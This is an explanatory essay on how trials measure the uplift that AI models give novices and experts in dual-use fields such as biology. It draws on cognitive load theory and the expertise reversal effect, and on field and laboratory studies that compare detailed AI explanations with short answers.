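# Do Step-by-Step AI Explanations Help Novices More Than Experts in Dangerous Domains?

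## What uplift means and how to compare it between novices and experts

Large language models are AI systems that generate text in reply to written requests. Since late 2024, several developers have offered reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and can explain the steps in as much detail as the user wants. This ability can help a student follow a calculation, and it can also help someone carry out a laboratory procedure or analyse an unfamiliar program. Biology and cybersecurity are dual-use fields, meaning that much of the knowledge that protects people or computers would also help someone harm them. Governments and AI companies therefore want to know how much AI help improves performance in these fields, and for whom.

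Suppose a beginner and a specialist each ask the same model why an experiment failed, and both get the same ranked list of likely causes, with a reason and a check to run for each. The beginner may have had no idea where to start. The specialist may have already known most of the answer, but may also be the only one who can act on the rest. Whose results improve more depends partly on the people and the model, and to a surprising degree on how we define "more".

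### How trials measure uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. If 15 in 100 people succeed with AI and 5 in 100 succeed without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The standard way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with AI or to join a control group, usually with ordinary internet access, then give both groups the same tasks and score the results in the same way. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in ability and motivation, so any later difference in results can be attributed to the AI. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, relies on this reasoning in a productivity trial with 500 online participants.

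Uplift can be zero or negative, although the word implies an improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label for that reason, and documents several conflicting uses. The British institute ties uplift to harmful tasks and bad actors, while OpenAI has used the word for the change from one model version to the next. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials. They keep the phrase "human uplift study" but call it a misnomer, since some of these studies find no gain.

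Uplift is also relative to the control group. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so a trial of an assistant measures the gain over autocomplete, not over coding without help. An "internet only" control group is also becoming harder to define. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines now build AI into their results, which exposes the control group to some of the treatment. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) therefore had control participants use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summaries. If control participants secretly use a chatbot at home, the measured uplift will usually be too small.

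Without AI, experts can normally draw on colleagues, specialist software and their own knowledge, which further complicates comparing them with novices. A trial that allows experts only a web browser removes the colleagues and software, so it probably overstates how much AI adds to their normal work.

### What a reasoning model shows its user

A reasoning model first generates a stretch of working, in which it restates the problem, tries approaches and checks intermediate results. Then it generates the answer. How much of the working the user can read depends on the model. Some openly released models, such as DeepSeek-R1, show all of it, while others show at most a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, sets out a strict policy: no setting returns the raw working, a different model writes the summary, and on the newest models even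 the summary stays hidden unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI does not return the text of its models' reasoning to developers either. (These are rules for programming interfaces; a chat application may display something different.)

When a developer withholds a model's working, the explanation users get is mostly the one in the answer itself. Anthropic uses the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 as an example. The bare result is 21. A step-by-step explanation names the method, repeated division with remainders, and shows each step. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and 21 divides 147 exactly. A mathematician may want only the number, but a pupil can follow the steps and perhaps do the next problem alone.

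The summary and the explanation are both text that the model generates, and even a fluent one may not describe how the model reached its answer. For uplift, this matters less than whether the steps are correct and the user can carry them out, but it does matter to a reader who judges the answer by how good the explanation sounds.

Most of what a chatbot gives its user is facts, finished code and bare results rather than explanation. A trial that compares a chatbot with a search engine measures the combined effect of everything the chatbot provides. To isolate the effect of step-by-step explanations, researchers would need another group that gets the same answers without the steps.

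### Who counts as a novice

A novice has little or no training in a task, and an expert has substantial training or experience in it. Both labels depend on the task as well as the person. Someone with a doctorate in plant biology can be a novice in one branch of virology, and a virologist who has always worked on computer models can be a novice at the laboratory bench. Zhang and colleagues define novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Their participants included people with backgrounds in English and philosophy, but also Python programmers with science and engineering degrees. The label is fair for the tasks in that trial, but it does not mean that the participants lacked technical skill.

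Skill with AI is separate from expertise in the domain. An AI company employee interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. The evaluation organisation METR likewise notes that a trial measures the model's capability combined with the participants' ability to use it. If the experts in a trial use chatbots every day and the novices do not, the comparison mixes domain experience with AI experience.

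Researchers can randomly assign access to AI, but not expertise that takes years of training. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, distinguishes two things that are both called interaction. The first is a difference in one treatment's effect between existing groups, such as people born in Australia and people born in Egypt. The second is the joint effect of two treatments. Comparisons between novices and experts are of the first kind. They can show that the experts in a study gained more or less than the novices, but not that expertise was the reason.

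Researchers also cannot recruit would-be attackers, the people of most concern, so they study students and professionals, who have different motives and constraints.

### Four ways to measure the same gain

In a hypothetical example, 5% of novices and 60% of experts complete a task without AI, compared with 15% of novices and 75% of experts with AI.

| Measure | Novices (5% to 15%) | Experts (60% to 75%) | Larger gain |
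|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 10 points | 15 points | Experts |
| Ratio of success rates | 3 | 1.25 | Novices |
| Odds ratio | about 3.4 | 2 | Novices |
| Share of failures removed | about 11% | about 38% | Experts |

The difference subtracts one success rate from the other, and the ratio divides them. The odds ratio divides the odds of success with AI by the odds without it, where the odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Experts go from 60/40, or 1.5, to 75/25, or 3, so their odds ratio is 2. Novices go from 5/95 to 15/85, so theirs is about 3.4. Researchers often report odds ratios because logistic regression, a common statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. Readers often mistake them for ratios of success rates, but the two are roughly equal only when success is rare. The novices' odds ratio of 3.4 is close to their success-rate ratio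 of 3. AI made the experts only a quarter more likely to succeed, even though their odds doubled.

The interaction effect is the difference between the two groups' uplifts. In percentage points, it is (75 − 60) − (15 − 5), or 5 points in the experts' favour. On a ratio scale, the same data favour the novices, because the experts' ratio of 1.25 divided by the novices' ratio of 3 is about 0.42, which is below 1.

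In Bulbulia's example, one group goes from 5 to 10 and another from 15 to 20, so the differences are equal but the ratios are 2 and about 1.33. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) reports the general result that if two factors both affect an outcome and their effects show no interaction as differences, they must show one as ratios, and vice versa. Expertise affects success at nearly any technical task, so wherever AI also affects success, the uplift of novices and experts will differ on at least one of these scales. We therefore learn very little from the bare finding that it differs.

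Which measure to prefer depends on the purpose. VanderWeele and Knol make a strong case for always looking at the difference, using the example of a scarce drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is higher in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses cure three more people there and five more in the second. Likewise, for harm, multiplying the difference by the number of people who try gives the number of additional successes. A ratio is useful for showing how far a group has moved from the record on which defenders based their plans. Either measure can be reasonable, but it isn't reasonable to choose one after seeing the results, and Bulbulia advises researchers to state the scale before they estimate anything.

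### Ceilings, floors and small samples

A ceiling effect occurs when people already score so well that the test has little or no room to show improvement. Experts who succeed 95% of the time without AI can gain at most 5 percentage points. The ceiling limits ratios even more. In the invented example, the experts start at 60%, so no AI system could raise their success rate by a factor of more than 1.67, while the novices' rate tripled. Educational psychologists have found that guidance that helps beginners can lose its benefit or do harm as learners gain knowledge, which they call the expertise reversal effect. A test that is too easy for experts can produce the same apparent loss of benefit, but not the harm.

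A floor effect is the opposite problem, where the task is so hard that almost everyone fails with or without help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial with 153 novices, split into two groups of nearly equal size, in which 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6% of the internet group (about five) completed a whole sequence of laboratory tasks. These results rule out a very large effect on completion but leave many other possibilities open. Some of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommend scoring each step of a task separately, which recovers some of the lost information.

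Even with a well-chosen task, comparing two uplifts takes far more participants than detecting one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts the requirement at about four times the sample if the difference between the uplifts is as large as the overall effect, and more if it is smaller. In the invented example, by the usual formula (an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level), detecting the novices' gain takes about 140 people per arm and detecting the experts' takes about 150. Detecting the 5-point difference between the two gains takes roughly 1,900 people in each of the four groups, or 7,600 in all. The median study in the interviews of Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants. In a trial of that size, a finding of "no significant difference between novices and experts" is almost no evidence that their gains are equal.

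Some researchers would drop the statistical test. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do, because regulators do not currently face a single go/no-go decision that depends on one number. Such descriptions can show why an expert ignored good advice or a novice followed bad advice, but they cannot settle which group gained more. That seems to require larger trials or pooling several small ones.

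### Who gains, who ends up ahead and who becomes dangerous

Discussions of uplift often combine three questions that can each have a different answer: who gains most from AI, who ends up most capable, and who first becomes able to do serious harm.

In the invented example, novices gain more by ratio and experts gain more by difference, but experts end up far more capable by either measure, at 75% against 15%. In a real study, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets of biology questions that had expert scores. This result compares final levels. Because the experts worked without AI, it doesn't show how much AI would have raised their scores or which group gains more from it.

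Uplift makes someone newly able to do serious harm only if it carries them past a threshold, and several AI companies tie their safeguards to thresholds of this kind. A small gain can be enough for someone already close to the threshold, while a large gain can still leave a beginner well short. Suppose, in another invented example, that a harmful project has five separate steps, each as hard as the task in the table. Success at each step is independent of the others, and no retries are allowed. The experts' chance of finishing rises from about 8% to about 24%. The novices' chance rises 243-fold, from about one in 3 million to about one in 13,000, but an individual novice still almost certainly fails. Whether novices matter as a group then depends on how many of them try and whether real projects allow retries.

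Trials so far have provided more evidence about novices than about this last comparison. METR observes that the 153-person laboratory trial directly tested one route to harm, a novice doing bench work they could not otherwise do. Trials of expert teams working on new designs would be much harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define for novel research than for an established procedure.

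## Why worked examples help beginners and can hinder experts

Since the 1980s, psychologists have run experiments, mostly in school mathematics and technical training, to test who benefits from seeing the steps of a solution. The results are usually explained by cognitive load theory, which grew out of the observation that students could solve a puzzle without learning anything from it.

In the puzzle, undergraduates had to turn one number into another using two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting a fixed number. *Cognitive Load Theory and Mathematics Learning* (Aditomo, 2009) gives an example in which the fixed number is 69 and 31 becomes 93, then 24, then 72, then the target, 3. The solution to every problem was to alternate the two moves until the target came up. In *Story of a Research Program*, a memoir of the work he led in Sydney, Sweller (2016) recalls that the students rarely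 failed a problem but very few noticed the rule. He thought they could have solved any problem of this kind at once if he had told them the rule.

### How searching for a solution gets in the way of learning

Cognitive load theory explains the puzzle result with two kinds of memory. Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about, and according to Aditomo's summary it can keep only about five new items for several seconds. Long-term memory stores what the person has learned, much of it as schemas, which are organised bodies of knowledge that let someone treat many details as one unit. Kalyuga gives an example in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* (2018). Someone who knows that 25 × 4 is 100 can work out 25 × 25 × 4 in their head as 25 × 100, while someone who doesn't has to keep track of partial products.

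A person without a schema for a problem has to search for a solution, typically by means-ends analysis: they compare the present state with the goal, find a move that reduces a difference between the two, and repeat. Suppose a beginner has to solve a = ag + b for a. They might subtract b from both sides and divide by g, only to find that a still appears on both sides. To choose the next move, they have to keep in mind the original equation, the form they are aiming for, what they have already tried and which rules of algebra might apply. They may well reach the answer, a = b/(1 − g), but with little capacity left to notice the general method, which is to collect the terms containing a and factor out a. Sweller made this argument in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) and supported it with a computer model.

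If chasing a goal interferes with learning, removing the goal should help. Sweller and Marvin Levine found that people given puzzles without a specific goal did substantially better on later puzzles. Sweller's colleagues then got the same effect in geometry and physics, using instructions such as "find the value of as many angles as possible" in place of "find angle X". These experiments are fairly good evidence for the mechanism, because both groups solved problems and only the goal differed.

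### Studying the solution instead

A worked example is a problem shown with its full step-by-step solution for a learner to study. *Learning from Examples*, a research review by Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000), includes one about a box with three red balls and two white ones. The problem is to find the chance of drawing a red ball and then a white one, without putting the first ball back. The first step gives 3/5 for the red ball. The second gives 2/4 for the white one, since only four balls remain, and the third multiplies the two to get 3/10. A learner who reads this doesn't have to work out the next step, and can think instead about why the denominator changed from 5 to 4.

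In 1985, Sweller and Cooper tested the idea in five algebra experiments. The first compared Year 9, Year 11 and university students. The more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at distinguishing similar-looking equations that need different solutions, which is consistent with their having more schemas. In the other four experiments, Year 9 pupils either studied worked examples or solved the equivalent problems. Studying the examples took much less time, and pupils who did so then solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving*, Matuschak's reading notes on the paper, gives figures for the fifth experiment, which held study time equal. The worked-example group took roughly half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors.

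The advantage disappeared when the test problems differed even modestly from the ones the pupils had studied. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners have only a few narrow schemas, and that general rules may come only with a lot of practice on a wider range of problems. Later studies extended the benefit somewhat. In one that Atkinson and colleagues describe, college students learned to solve word problems about people working at different rates. Those who had studied a simple example and a complex one did best on the eight test problems, ahead of students who had studied one example and a list of general steps.

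Sweller's group expected to find the same benefit in geometry and physics, but they found no significant difference, and in one experiment the pupils who had studied worked examples were slower on the test than those who had solved problems. It took the group several years to work out why. A geometry solution usually sits beside its diagram, so a learner who reads "angle ABC" has to hold that in mind while looking for the angle. When Rohani Tarmizi and Sweller moved the statements onto the diagram, pupils who studied worked examples did better than those who solved problems.

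*Cognitive load theory as an aid for instructional design* (Cooper, 1990) describes a similar comparison in elementary electrical engineering, with instructions for testing the insulation of wiring. Trainees whose instructions combined text and diagram did better on both written and practical tests than trainees who had them separately, and they were still ahead three months later. Most experiments in this field test people on paper, within the hour, but this one shows that the format of an explanation can also affect practical performance and that the effect can last.

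### When the steps become redundant

Suppose the reader of the solution about the coloured balls has a degree in statistics. They recognise the type of problem at a glance and already know the procedure, so the three steps contain nothing new. But text on the page is hard to ignore, and reading it means checking each step against what they would have done anyway. Kalyuga argues that this checking takes up working memory that the expert would otherwise use on the problem. Sweller's group had already found the same effect in simpler material. If a diagram shows blood flowing from the left ventricle to the aorta, a sentence underneath repeating this is unnecessary, and in their experiments such extra information often made learning worse.

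Lost practice, rather than distraction, could explain why worked examples hinder experts. Atkinson and colleagues describe the learning of a skill as four overlapping stages: imitating examples, working from verbal rules, performing smoothly and automatically, and finally recalling solutions directly from memory. Examples help most in the first stage and at the start of the second. Becoming fast takes practice, so a more advanced learner who spends an hour reading solutions loses an hour of practice. Unneeded help may also bore or irritate people who feel competent. The explanation matters for someone who wants a finished task rather than a lesson, because they lose nothing by missing the practice, but distraction would still hinder them.

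Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001) studied apprentices in mechanical trades who were learning about relay circuits and how to program them. Inexperienced apprentices either studied a series of worked examples or solved problems. At first, the worked-example group did better on the tests and rated the mental load as lower. As the apprentices gained experience, the examples became redundant and problem solving produced better results. The more experienced learners were apprentices further into their training, still far from being master electricians.

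Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003) reviewed a number of such results and named them in *The expertise reversal effect*. The term covers advantages that shrink or vanish as well as those that reverse. Only a reversal is strong evidence, because a ceiling effect or comparing groups by ratios instead of differences can shrink an advantage but cannot turn a benefit into harm.

Kalyuga reports a reversal in an experiment with Shakespeare's plays. Novices learned more when extracts came with a line-by-line modern translation and explanatory notes, but Shakespeare experts learned more from the text alone. The experts who had the notes also reported a higher mental load, apparently because they could not stop comparing the notes with their own interpretation. Another study he describes found only a loss of benefit. Prompts at first helped university students who were keeping a learning journal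 for a psychology course. By the second half of the semester, the prompts made no difference to what they learned, though the students who still had them put in less effort.

Researchers can also create a small difference in knowledge by random assignment. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) reports an experiment in which 93 students learned about statistical data analysis from an introductory text and a computer program. The researchers turned some of the students into "experts" by adding examples and illustrations to their introductory text, and gave explanations to some students in each group. The reversal appeared on questions that required students to apply the material in new ways, but not on questions that tested memory. This design avoids the usual problem that experts differ from novices in more than knowledge, but there were only about 23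 students per condition, and the "experts" had only read a better introductory text than the novices.

Throughout this literature, "expertise" means narrow knowledge of the task at hand, not professional mastery, as Kalyuga says explicitly. He adds that even when worked examples help novices and hinder experts, the experts usually still outperform the novices under both teaching methods.

### How large the reversal is

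In 2025, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis of the effect in the journal *Learning and Instruction*. They pooled 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, comparing teaching that gives a lot of support with teaching that gives little. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an account written for teachers, sets out the main results:

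| Learners | Effect of high support compared with low support | Average learner with high support scores above |
|---|---|---|
| Low prior knowledge | +0.505 standard deviations | about 69% of similar learners with low support |
| High prior knowledge | −0.428 standard deviations | about 33% of similar learners with low support |

The last column follows from the effect sizes if scores have a bell-shaped distribution. With no effect, both figures would be 50%. The difference between the two rows, called the interaction effect, is about 0.93 standard deviations, which is large for educational research. On average, the knowledgeable learners did worse with more support.

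The reversal was larger among older students and strongest in higher education, although few studies covered primary schools. It was weaker in languages and the humanities, which makes the Shakespeare result somewhat unusual. The effect is probably strongest in technical university subjects, which are the closest among those studied to biology and cybersecurity.

The direction of the two effects seems more trustworthy than their exact size. Knowledge and support are both matters of degree, and a "high-knowledge" learner in one study might count as a novice in another. Published studies also tend to overstate effects because null results are less likely to be published. Research on the expertise reversal effect could be especially prone to this bias because the field is named after the reversal it studies.

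### Learners who explain the steps to themselves

Beginners with similar prior knowledge can still differ in how much they learn from an example. In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues studied college students who knew no physics as they worked through elementary physics examples. Atkinson and colleagues call this the most influential study of how individuals differ in their use of examples. Most worked examples leave the reasons for some steps unstated. Some students stopped at these steps and came up with their own justifications, which Chi's group called self-explanation. Those students later solved more problems than the others.

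The more successful students gave more explanations, including more about the underlying structure of the problem, and judged more accurately what they did and didn't understand. When solving problems later, they looked back at the examples less often, and looked for something specific when they did.

Since the students chose whether to explain, this could just mean that abler students explain more. Training experiments address that objection. In one, Alexander Renkl and colleagues trained half of the learners in self-explanation for about 15 minutes, while the rest practised thinking aloud. Everyone then studied examples of interest calculations. The training raised the amount of self-explanation by about two standard deviations and improved results on new problems. On problems close to the examples, learners with little prior knowledge tended to gain most.

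The benefit is not universal. Nathan and colleagues found that similar training helped with algebra story problems but not with rearranging equations, perhaps because a purely mechanical procedure leaves little to explain. Aditomo's review includes three studies in which adding self-explanation to worked examples failed to improve learning, and in one of them the prompts made results worse.

Without prompting, most people don't explain much to themselves as they study examples. Renkl sorted college students by how they did this and found two successful styles. Some students predicted the next step and then checked whether they were right, and others related each step to the principle behind it. But most read passively and spent very little time on the examples. Complete solutions seem to make it easier to read without thinking, and leaving blanks in them can help. Robin Stark had learners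 fill in the blanks and then told them whether they were right. These learners reread and paraphrased less than learners with complete examples, and did better on new problems.

### Examples with mistakes in them

Teachers sometimes give students an erroneous example, a solution with a deliberate mistake in it, hoping they will learn to avoid that mistake. Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, pooled 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared such examples with correct ones or with problem solving. The average benefit was statistically significant but small, at 0.136 standard deviations. It would put the average learner ahead of about 55% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no benefit.

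Learners learned more when they were prompted to explain the mistake, or were given an explanation, than when they got neither. Alemdag and colleagues' average is therefore a poor guide to what happens when someone meets an unplanned, unexplained mistake, as chatbot users often do. It also measures how much people learned, not whether they would have spotted the mistake on their own.

### Objections to the theory

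The oldest complaint about cognitive load theory is that cognitive load is hard to measure well. Researchers commonly ask learners to rate their own load on a scale developed by Fred Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer in the early 1990s. A single rating can show that a task felt demanding, but it can't separate intrinsic load, which comes from the complexity of the material, from extraneous load, which comes from poor presentation. The theory depends on that distinction. Aditomo's account includes a third kind, germane load, which leads directly to learning, while Kalyuga's more recent version uses only two.

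Without an independent measure of load, the theory can accommodate almost any result. If worked examples help, researchers can conclude that they reduced the unnecessary load, and if they fail, that they added to it. Sweller explained the failures in geometry this way, and he explained the results on spoken text similarly. Early experiments found that people learned better from a diagram with spoken text than from one with written text. When later studies found the opposite, he attributed it to long spoken passages being hard to hold in memory.

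Sweller has two decent replies. After the geometry examples failed, his group redesigned them and ran new experiments, which could have contradicted the theory but did not. The group also developed a way to estimate load without ratings, by counting how many pieces of information a learner has to consider at once. If the count is low, the theory predicts that the teaching format won't matter. But the count depends on what the learner already knows, so this only partly solves the problem. The comparisons between teaching methods are better supported than the theory, because they rest on test scores and would hold even if the account of working memory turned out to be wrong.

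Aditomo objects to the tests themselves. Nearly all of the 11 studies of mathematics learning he reviewed consisted of one short session followed immediately by a test on problems similar to those taught. These conditions favour worked examples, yet the results were mixed. Worked examples clearly beat problem solving in two studies of technical-school students. In the 1985 algebra experiments they had an advantage only on similar problems, and with primary pupils doing arithmetic they had none. Reviewers also disagree about one set of geometry experiments. Atkinson and colleagues count faster solutions as evidence of better learning, whereas Aditomo records no improvement. He concludes that there is little support for the strong claim, made by Sweller and two co-authors in 2006, that teaching with minimal guidance is generally inferior. His review is still reasonably consistent with the narrower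 claim that examples help beginners with problems of the kind they have just studied.

Other critics suspected that worked examples looked good only because the comparison group had to solve problems without help. *The worked-example effect* reports two experiments in which examples still had an advantage when both groups had help from a Cognitive Tutor, a computer program that guides students through problems. Some students used the standard program, and others used a version with worked examples that gradually left more steps to the student. In the first experiment, the students with examples reached about the same level of skill and understanding in less time. In the second, they again took less time and also gained a deeper conceptual understanding.

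The most direct challenge comes from research on "productive failure", learning scientist Manu Kapur's term for letting students attempt a problem, usually without success, before they are taught how to solve it. Cognitive load theory implies that the attempt is mostly wasted effort, but Kapur and others have found that it can improve students' grasp of the underlying concept, with less effect on how well they carry out the procedure. But in an experiment on fault-finding in electrical circuits, secondary-school novices learned more when they saw an example before trying a problem than when they tried the problem first.

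Sweller argues that advocates of discovery learning never produced a body of randomised trials that changed one thing at a time. That criticism seems too sweeping for productive failure, whose supporters have run controlled experiments and do teach the solution, though only after students have tried the problem. The two sides may partly be measuring different things. A beginner who soon has to carry out an unfamiliar procedure is probably better off seeing the example first, while a student with more time, and enough background to make a sensible attempt, may understand the idea better after trying the problem.

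## What the classroom findings predict about AI explanations

A beginner who asks a chatbot how to do something is roughly like a pupil studying a worked example. If the classroom findings carry over, a model's step-by-step explanations should help beginners a lot and experts little, and might even hinder the experts. But using a chatbot differs from a lesson in ways that affect this prediction.

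### Where the analogy is weak

Classroom studies compare two kinds of teaching, whereas uplift trials compare AI with no AI. Suppose an expert scores 70 on a task alone, 80 with a short answer from a model and 76 with a long explanation. The extra detail lowers the expert's score by 4 points, but a trial comparing the long explanation with no AI would still show a gain of 6. So even a strong expertise reversal effect implies only that long explanations help experts less than short answers do, not that AI makes experts worse.

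Classroom studies also differ from uplift trials in that students usually take the test after the examples are gone, so their scores measure learning. Participants in an uplift trial keep the AI while they work, so their scores measure how well they perform with help. Novices can copy a correct answer without learning anything, so their uplift could be much larger than the effects in the education literature.

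Teachers check their worked examples, so students can normally assume the steps are right. A chatbot's steps may be wrong, and the user is often the only one there to check them.

Finally, a chatbot user can ask for more or less detail. This should weaken the reversal, since an expert who finds the steps tedious can ask for just the result. But it isn't clear that experts ask for less detail and novices for more. *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025), a survey of 58 software users, found no correlation between how well people knew an app and how much detail they wanted. People may skim instead. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants spent much less time on an AI's suggestion and explanation when the suggestion confirmed their first choice, and failed an attention test inside the explanation. Kalyuga's account of the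 reversal depends on experts finding redundant text hard to ignore, so such skimming is some reason to expect a weaker effect with chatbots.

### Six predictions

With those caveats, the classroom research suggests six predictions. "Gain" here means the difference between results with and without AI, not the ratio.

1. Novices gain more than experts where the knowledge a task needs can be written down. The explanation gives them a usable substitute for a schema that experts already have.
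2. Detailed steps add little for experts and may slow them down. The comparison is with a short answer from the same model, not with having no AI.
3. Novices' gains shrink when the output contains errors they cannot spot. To someone without the knowledge to check it, a wrong step looks just like a right one, and later steps may depend on it.
4. Gains are largest at the start of a task, when a person with no idea where to begin has the most use for a plan. This is the loosest of the six, because the classroom evidence concerns early and late stages of training, not of a single job.
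5. Following steps raises assisted performance more than lasting skill. Most students read complete solutions passively, and someone who only wants a finished result has even less reason to stop and work out why each step is there.
6. Gains are small where success depends on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. Most of the classroom experiments used material like algebra, where the whole solution fits on a page.

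These predictions could be made to fit any result. If novices gain little, a defender of the theory can say that the task depended on tacit knowledge or that the model made mistakes. To avoid this, researchers need to decide which tasks depend on such knowledge before seeing the results, and to measure the model's error rate separately.

### The case that experts gain more

The rival hypothesis is that AI helps experts most, because they ask better questions, catch errors and can act on the answer. A novice whose experiment has failed may leave out the detail needed to diagnose the problem, accept a cause that an expert would immediately rule out, or lack the skill or equipment to apply the fix.

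Supporters of this view also have a good reply to the classroom evidence. In those experiments, researchers gave experts explanations of things the experts already knew. An expert using a chatbot chooses the questions and will mostly ask about things they don't know, so the steps won't be redundant. An expert may also need only one missing piece of information to finish a job.

The best evidence from ordinary work for the rival hypothesis is a randomised trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs running small businesses, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024). About half could message an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest got business guides, which almost nobody seems to have used. The assistant was set up to answer with three to five suggestions, each with its benefits and instructions for carrying it out,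 so its answers were fairly close to step-by-step explanations.

On average, the assistant made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. But among businesses that were above the median before the trial, those with the assistant did about 15% better than those without it, while among businesses below the median, they did about 8% worse. The gain could be chance (p = 0.07), but the evidence is stronger for the loss (p = 0.007) and for the gap between the two groups (p = 0.013). *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version later published in *Management Science*, puts the loss at nearly 10%.

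The stronger and weaker businesses got similar advice but acted on different suggestions from the roughly two dozen they received. Weaker businesses with the assistant were about 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention discounts or advertising, which cost money and may not bring in customers. Stronger businesses made more specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts. Better questions do not seem to explain the difference. Both groups sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics, and a statistical model trained on the messages couldn't tell the groups apart.

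The trial therefore supports the rival hypothesis's claim about judgement and contradicts its claim about questions. The analysis of the messages was exploratory, though, and Otis and colleagues sorted people by past revenue and profit, not by knowledge. Owners of stronger businesses may also have had more money to spend on good ideas.

### When following the advice is enough

A study of customer support found the opposite pattern. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. In the 2023 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 34% gain for novice and low-skilled workers and minimal impact on experienced and highly skilled ones. Since the experts' gain was close to zero, the novices gained more whether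 we compare differences or ratios.

The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. This looks a bit like a true reversal. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also suggests that AI can disrupt the workflows of top-performing agents. But these assistants mainly help agents decide what to tell the customer. Good agents may therefore do worse because they accept replies worse than their own, not because redundant explanations distract them.

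The support study also complicates the prediction about tacit knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that the assistant spread the best agents' habits to everyone else. They call these habits the "potentially tacit knowledge of more able workers" in an early abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI at Work* (2023). A model can apparently pass on know-how that nobody has stated as a rule if it shows up in what people write. Support agents' know-how shows up in their chats, but manual skill mostly leaves no written record.

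Otis and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results that seems plausible. In narrow tasks like customer support, the AI's advice is mostly good, so a novice does well by following it. Running a business is open-ended, and the advice mixes good and bad ideas that someone has to choose between. If that is right, novices should gain most from AI on well-defined tasks that the model does well, and experts should gain most when a person has to decide which suggestion fits.

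### Experiments that vary the explanation

Neither of these studies compared detailed explanations with bare answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) is the closest test of that comparison across levels of knowledge. In the study, 125 high-school graduates judged whether a model's answers to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry were right. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for judging correctly. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw the model's full reasoning or a summary of it. Before seeing each answer, they rated whether they could solve the problem themselves. The table shows how often they judged the answer correctly.

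| Participant's rating of the problem | Answer only | Summary of reasoning | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer immediately | 80.0% | 79.2% | 63.6% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 51.8% | 61.7% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 57.0% | 58.9% |

The full reasoning helped by about 12 points when people couldn't solve the problem and hurt by about 16 when they knew the answer, as the expertise reversal effect predicts. The short summary did almost no harm to people who knew the answer, which suggests that the amount of detail was the problem.

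The top row is weak evidence because each condition had only 25 participants judging eight answers each, and few of them would have known the answers to problems this hard. Palod and colleagues do not report how many judgements each percentage rests on, but 63.6% could be as few as 7 out of 11. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and they judged a finished answer rather than carrying out a task.

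A larger comparison found no reversal. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with advice from a model that was right 80% of the time. Adding written reasons to the model's verdict raised accuracy from 70.3% to 72.6% for the tutors and from 74.2% to 74.8% for the others, but neither change was statistically significant. It also slowed both groups, from about 6 seconds per item to 10 for the tutors and from 7 to 12 for the others. However, the tutors were hardly experts at this task, since they did no better than the others without AI.

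In another experiment, reported in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Siyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an AI assistant give novices step-by-step directions and experts short, technical answers during timed exams about a software product. Novices scored 49% with the standard assistant and 56% with the personalized one. Experts' scores rose from 68% to 74%, while intermediate users' fell from 56% to 51%. The analysis included only 13 people, so these changes amount to a handful of questions. The experiment also didn't test giving experts the novices' version.

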